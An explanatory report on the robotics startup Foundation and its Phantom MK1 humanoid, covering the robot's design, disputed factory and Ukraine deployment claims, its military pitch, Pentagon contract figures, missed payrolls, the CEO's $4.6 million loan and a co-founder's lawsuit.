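The sources may agree only because they all copied their information from Foundation. Humanoid.guide's directory entry *Phantom MK1* lists the robot as a prototype and marks it "Not Verified".

Each degree of freedom is one independent way the robot can move, such as bending an elbow or rotating a wrist. Actuators, which combine a motor with gears, produce these movements. Most sources say the MK1's actuators are cycloidal. In this design, the motor makes a disc wobble inside a ring of pins, and the disc turns much more slowly than the motor but with much more force. NeuronFeed instead describes rolling-contact gearboxes and says Foundation avoided cycloidal drives.

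The peak torque is enough to hold 20 kg about 80 cm from a joint, ignoring the arm's own weight. Foundation also says it takes less than 1 newton-meter to push the actuators backward. An arm that bumped into a worker should therefore give way instead of continuing to push, which matters because Foundation wants to put the robot next to people.

The MK1 relies on cameras instead of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A large language model turns a request such as "bring me something healthy to eat" into a list of steps: find the apple, pick it up, put it on the table. A second model works out how to move the arms and hands to complete each step. Pathak told Asplund that the first model was close to a commodity and that Foundation could adapt Meta's freely available Llama model for it. Nothing good was available to buy for the second, so his engineers spent much of their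 time on it.

Sacra also describes a "fleet coherence" system that lets the robots share information and divide up tasks. Pathak told Asplund that this was a long-term plan and that the robots he was sending out in 2025 would mostly work independently.

### What visitors saw

The prototype made its public debut in February 2025, performing as a DJ at a San Francisco nightclub using preprogrammed motions, according to Chipsilicon. The performance therefore did not show whether the robot could make its own decisions or copy a person's movements.

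CNET's Jesse Orrall visited Foundation's headquarters in October 2025 and controlled the MK1 himself. In *Humanoid Robots Headed to War?*, he described wearing a virtual-reality headset that tracked his hands while the robot mirrored his movements. He saw it punch, walk, fall over and dance. This was a good test of the robot's body and remote controls, but it showed little about whether the robot could do a job by itself. Newsweek's reporter also saw a demonstration, and *Ultimate Warrior?* (Miller, 2025) concluded that there was "still a ways to go."

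The MK1 was still limited when the BBC visited in 2026. Pathak pushed it to show that it could keep its balance, and it played with children's blocks to generate training data, according to the BBC report, republished by Hiru News as *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield*. It had no battery, could not get up after a fall, and had hands too weak and clumsy for demanding work, according to Humanoid.guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*. The weak hands are a bigger problem than the missing battery, since a factory could plug the robot in but needs it mainly to handle objects.

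### Claims of factory work

Pathak told Asplund that the first robots would go to a carmaker he did not name. Foundation later claimed that MK1s helped build 24,000 vehicles in 2025, according to Simplify's job listing *Chief Designer*. The blog Intuitive fred888 (2026) quotes Foundation's home page as also advertising pilots in consumer goods, beverage and glass manufacturing.

All of these claims come from Foundation, and no customer has clearly confirmed them in public. The claimed 24,000 vehicles over eight months is about 100 a day, so a single robot handling one part on one production line could have "helped build" all of them. It would be more useful to know how many hours the robots worked, how often a person had to step in, and whether the carmaker kept them.

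It is also unclear how many robots Foundation had in use. In December 2025, Foundation planned to finish 40 that year, then build 10,000 in 2026 and 40,000 in 2027, according to Assembly Magazine's *Start-up Aims to Make Humanoid Robots for Military* (2025). Chipsilicon says Foundation had built and delivered more than 40 by that month, but Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that it had deployed only about 10. Both counts could be true if most of the robots stayed with Foundation or went out only for short trials.

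## Military robots, unpaid staff and a co-founder's lawsuit, 2025 to December 2026

### The turn to defense

During 2025 Foundation shifted its main pitch from factories to the military. Pathak had already named defense among the company's markets in his interview with Sacra early that year, but the shift surprised some of his staff. A former employee told Focal News that at least two colleagues quit over the change and that "nobody was comfortable with it."

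By November 2025 Foundation was in talks with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Pathak told Newsweek that the first step was a robot able to do "anything humans do." According to NextGen Defense, the jobs he had in mind included surveillance, carrying weapons to soldiers, and entering buildings and caves ahead of them. He planned to build 50,000 Phantoms for the US military by the end of 2027. The Next Web contrasted targets like this with how little money the company had raised.

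### Pathak's case for armed humanoids

Pathak mainly argues that robots should take the risks that soldiers take now. He described them as a "first line of defense" that would reduce casualties in ground fighting, according to NewsNation's *AI-powered soldiers*. He also argues that armed robots could be more precise than soldiers and cause less collateral damage, according to Wirebyte's summary of the BBC's report. His co-founder Mike LeBlanc went further and spoke of "a moral imperative" to send robots to war instead of people.

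Pathak also argued for the robots as a deterrent, telling NextGen Defense that if the US military could show it had 100,000 working robots, enemies would mostly choose not to fight.

Several major robotics companies have pledged not to weaponize their machines. Pathak told Assembly Magazine that pretending robots don't need weapons "sounds virtuous on face value, but it really isn't." He argues that refusing to arm robots leaves human soldiers in danger. His argument is convincing for work such as delivering supplies or recovering the wounded, but a robot can do those jobs without a gun. The deterrence argument also has a weakness, because a government that expects to lose machines instead of soldiers may find it easier to start a war.

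Foundation says it would not give Phantom full autonomy in combat decisions. That could mean a person approves every shot, or only chooses an area and lets the robot pick its targets. Close control would probably be difficult at the scale Pathak wants. He had estimated that full-time teleoperation takes three operators per robot, so the 100,000 robots he wants would need 300,000 people unless they did much of their work without a person at the controls.

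### The robots sent to Ukraine

In February 2026 Foundation said it had sent two Phantom MK1s to Ukraine to test supply runs and reconnaissance. According to The Next Web, the company called this the first known deployment of humanoid robots in a combat theater and said the tests had US government backing and involved Ukrainian officials. Many outlets repeated the claim. In November, Wilkins was still writing that the robots had gone to the front lines.

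The best evidence suggests that the robots were never demonstrated in Ukraine. Craig Smith, a journalist who accompanied the team, told Focal News that they never crossed the border. Brave1, a Ukrainian defense technology organization, confirmed that no demonstrations took place. LeBlanc then backed down by email, saying he had not meant to imply that any had. Foundation may well have shipped two robots toward Ukraine and held meetings about them, but there is no good evidence that the robots did anything in a war zone.

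The robot's condition also makes the claim unlikely. Besides lacking a battery, the MK1 is neither dustproof nor waterproof, according to Humanoid.guide.

Pathak nevertheless presented Ukraine as the start of a quick expansion. "We want to be able to validate this year and scale next year," he told Semafor in April. Reports differ on Foundation's timetable for the US military. The Next Web reported that the company wanted robots on American front lines within 18 months, while eWeek's *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military Missions* said the company hoped to begin testing with the military in 12 to 18 months.

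### Eric Trump and the border-patrol talks

Eric Trump, a son of President Donald Trump, invested in Foundation and later became its chief strategy adviser. In April 2026 he appeared on Fox News with Pathak and said he had got involved to help the United States beat China in humanoid robots. He said Pathak was "doing a phenomenal job."

How much Trump does for the company is unclear. His spokesperson told the Financial Times that he has "no involvement" in its management, operations, strategic decisions or government contract work, according to Economy Media's *Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup Foundation Misses Payroll, CNBC Says* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with his title of chief strategy adviser. He may mainly have lent his name and made television appearances.

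Foundation also sought work on the US-Mexico border. LeBlanc met Rabbi Yehuda Kaploun, President Trump's nominee for antisemitism envoy, at a Washington hotel to discuss robots that could guard diplomats and synagogues. He then contacted the Department of Homeland Security about border patrols, de Boer reported in *SF Startup Pitches Trump on Militarizing Humanoid Robots*. In April Pathak said that Foundation was "in conversations with almost all national security government bodies," including Homeland Security, Wilkins reported. There is no public sign that the talks led to a contract.

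### The $24 million in Pentagon contracts

De Boer reported in March 2026 that Foundation had $10 million in defense contracts. In April, Fox Business anchor Maria Bartiromo announced that the company had "just secured" a $24 million Pentagon contract, and Semafor reported a recent deal of the same size.

Federal spending records show no such contract with Foundation, according to Focal News. They show only contracts with its subsidiary, Boardwalk Robotics. Those contracts total $3.22 million, about 13% of the claimed amount.

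The larger number may have come from an award to IHMC, a Florida research institute that works with Boardwalk. Focal News notes that IHMC had secured the award a year earlier, apparently for about $24 million. Foundation might expect a share of that work as a partner, but it would be misleading to call the whole sum Foundation's.

CNBC's sources said the contracts came with Boardwalk when Foundation bought it. They were research agreements under which the military was paying for studies and prototypes, and it had not committed to buying the Phantom.

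The announcement caused a political row anyway. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called the situation "corruption in plain sight," and House Democrats asked inspectors general to review contracts tied to the president's family, according to Hoodline (2026). Foundation replied that Eric Trump had been an investor before he became an adviser and shared its goal of strengthening American manufacturing. The Boardwalk purchase gives the company a better defense, because any contract that Boardwalk already held in 2024 can't have been a reward for Eric Trump's later work as an adviser. His name could still have helped Foundation get meetings, and it could help the company win future contracts.

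### The Phantom MK-2

Foundation intends its second robot, the Phantom MK-2, to overcome the MK1's limits. The aluminum humanoid is about 6 feet tall and weighs 200 pounds, and Pathak says it is strong enough to pick up a person. Foundation also promises a large battery and protection from the elements. In July 2026 the company announced a partnership with the chipmaker AMD, whose Ryzen AI Embedded X100 processors will run the robot, according to Simplify.

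In April, Pathak told Fox Business that the MK-2 would be "the strongest humanoid robot that exists anywhere in the world, including China." As of mid-November, nobody outside the company could check this, because the robot had not yet made its public debut.

The MK1 may have a bigger problem than strength. In July 2026 Foundation had the robot try to load mortar shells for a visitor, but it failed to complete the task in 15 minutes. After watching a video of the demonstration, Scott Patterson, a Marine veteran who runs a laundry robotics startup, told Focal News, "You don't need a humanoid robot for that," and suggested building an automated turret instead.

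Pathak's general reply to this kind of criticism is that one humanoid could do many jobs in places designed for people, such as buildings and tunnels. This argument is stronger for searching a house than for firing a mortar, because the military can design a mortar and its loader together. A robot that does many jobs must also do each one well enough to be useful, and the MK1 could not do the mortar job.

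### Missed paydays

Foundation had been trying since at least January 2026 to raise hundreds of millions of dollars at a $3 billion valuation, three times the valuation it had sought in late 2025. Some potential investors worried about how Pathak governed the company. He was its only board member and owned most of its shares, so nobody could overrule him.

In August, Foundation did not have enough cash for its payroll, and employees waited about two days to be paid, until an existing investor provided a short-term loan, according to EconoTimes' *Foundation Employees Had Not Received Wages as of Nov. 14* (2026). Foundation paid employees on October 15 but missed the next payday, on October 30.

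Pathak wrote to staff on November 8 that this was "a timing issue, not an existential one." He was counting on Base Group, a South Korean conglomerate, to invest $150 million, about seven times what Foundation was known to have raised. In another email four days later, he called the deal a long-term partnership and said the two companies would set up a joint venture to supply aluminum for the robots and lithium for their batteries. Reuters obtained both emails and reported on them in *Exclusive-South Korean firm plans $150 million lifeline for Eric Trump-backed robot maker* (Jeans, 2026).

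Base was more cautious, and its spokesperson confirmed to Jeans only that it was "considering" an investment. The company also had political reasons to be careful. It had worked with the Trump Organization since at least 2017, and in August Democratic senators had asked whether the $2 million it paid the organization in 2025 was connected to its efforts to get relief from US aluminum tariffs.

On Friday, November 20, Foundation told employees that their health insurance had ended as of October. Anyone who had seen a doctor since then could not be sure who would pay the bill. The company offered to reimburse November premiums under COBRA, a federal law that lets workers temporarily keep an employer's health plan, and said it was signing up a new provider. It blamed Rippling, which had administered its payroll and benefits. Rippling disputed this and pointed to clients that fail to meet their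 payroll and benefits obligations, according to *Eric Trump-Backed Humanoid Startup Foundation Loses Staff Health Benefits* (Faisal, 2026).

Foundation then paid a month of back wages but missed the November payroll for most of its workers. CNBC reported on December 3 that Pathak was still seeking the Base money, along with a bridge loan to keep the company going.

### The $4.6 million loan

CNBC's first report on the missed payroll, published on November 14, also revealed that Pathak had borrowed $4.6 million from Foundation. People familiar with the matter said he used it to buy a home. Property records show that in October 2025 a company whose only principal was Pathak paid the same amount for a property in Sausalito, across the bay from San Francisco.

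Early coverage, including Economy Media's, almost certainly misdated the loan to 2024. Pathak told employees that he and the company agreed to it in August 2025, and the court documents in LeBlanc's lawsuit give the same month, although the two men agree on little else. The date also fits the purchase two months later.

Pathak told staff that the loan "had no relationship to the current cash situation." He called it short-term and said he had put his own money into Foundation and took only a nominal salary. He may be right that the loan did not cause the crisis, since it came a year before the first late payroll. But it was more than a fifth of the roughly $21 million the company was known to have raised, and Foundation could not use that money for wages until he repaid it. There is no public sign that he has repaid it.

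He also approved the loan himself. He was the only director at the time, so nobody independent considered whether it was good for the company. This is a clear conflict of interest, though no court has found that he broke the law. He had reportedly borrowed from Synapse too when he ran it.

It is also unclear which investors knew about the loan. LeBlanc says Pathak did not disclose it to investors or mention it when raising money, but Economy Media notes other reports that existing investors knew about it. Some existing investors could have known while other existing or potential investors did not.

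### LeBlanc's dismissal and lawsuit

LeBlanc wanted Pathak to repay the loan to ease the cash shortage and asked Foundation's in-house lawyer for the paperwork. Pathak fired LeBlanc on November 25. On December 2, LeBlanc sued Pathak and the company in Los Angeles County Superior Court, alleging wrongful termination, whistleblower retaliation, defamation and unpaid wages. *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (Focal News, 2026) and *Robot-Soldier Startup Foundation Erupts in Founder Lawsuit as CEO Fires Co-Founder* (Faisal, 2026) describe each side's main claims.

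| Issue | LeBlanc | Pathak or Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissal | Retaliation for raising concerns about the loan and missed payroll | "Embezzlement, misappropriation, or fraud" by LeBlanc |
| The loan | Pathak used company money for a house and misled investors about it | A short-term loan unrelated to the cash shortage |
| Pathak's conduct | A "serial fraudster" who treats Foundation's money as his own | He put in his own money and takes a nominal salary |

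No court has ruled on the dispute, and LeBlanc denies the accusations against him. The termination letter did not describe a specific incident, according to Business Insider, which reviewed the complaint. This weakens Foundation's position, but the company may give details when it answers the lawsuit. The timing supports LeBlanc's case because he was dismissed soon after asking for the loan documents. But he has a financial interest in the outcome, since he says a dismissal for cause puts his shares at risk.

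On November 30, Foundation fired the four Los Angeles employees who had reported to LeBlanc. Pathak said the company was moving their work to its San Francisco headquarters. Arjun Sethi, the third co-founder, has also left, though his firm, Tribe Capital, remains one of the main investors.

### Suppliers and a former engineer

LeBlanc alleges in his complaint that Foundation owes about $7 million to suppliers and other creditors. One of them, the South Korean manufacturer Baro Studio, had already sued Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court in August 2026 for $1.25 million in unpaid manufacturing costs. A judge has apparently ruled in Baro's favor, but it is unclear how broad the ruling is or whether Foundation has paid anything.

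The case also gives details of Foundation's production plans. In 2025 the company ordered $2.2 million of components from Baro as part of a plan to build 100 robots. Its public target for 2026 was 10,000. Foundation may have intended to place much larger orders later, but it was already struggling to pay for this one.

Foundation fired Brandon Shrewsbury, its chief robotics engineer, without cause in December 2025, six weeks before his first stock options would have vested. His claim is smaller, for $100,000 in severance and expenses, and in July 2026 he asked the San Francisco court to send it to arbitration. In a February text message included in court documents, Jack Doan, who was or had been the company's head of people, apologized for the delay and said the payment was still in Pathak's "pending approval queue." The delay recalls the complaint from Synapse employees that Pathak kept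 too many decisions to himself.

### Pathak's position in December 2026

On December 6, 2026, Faisal still described Pathak as Foundation's chief executive, only director and largest owner. Both of Pathak's co-founders had left, and most of his employees were waiting for their November pay. Synapse's board had been able to discuss removing him in 2023, but Foundation's board could not remove him without his own vote.
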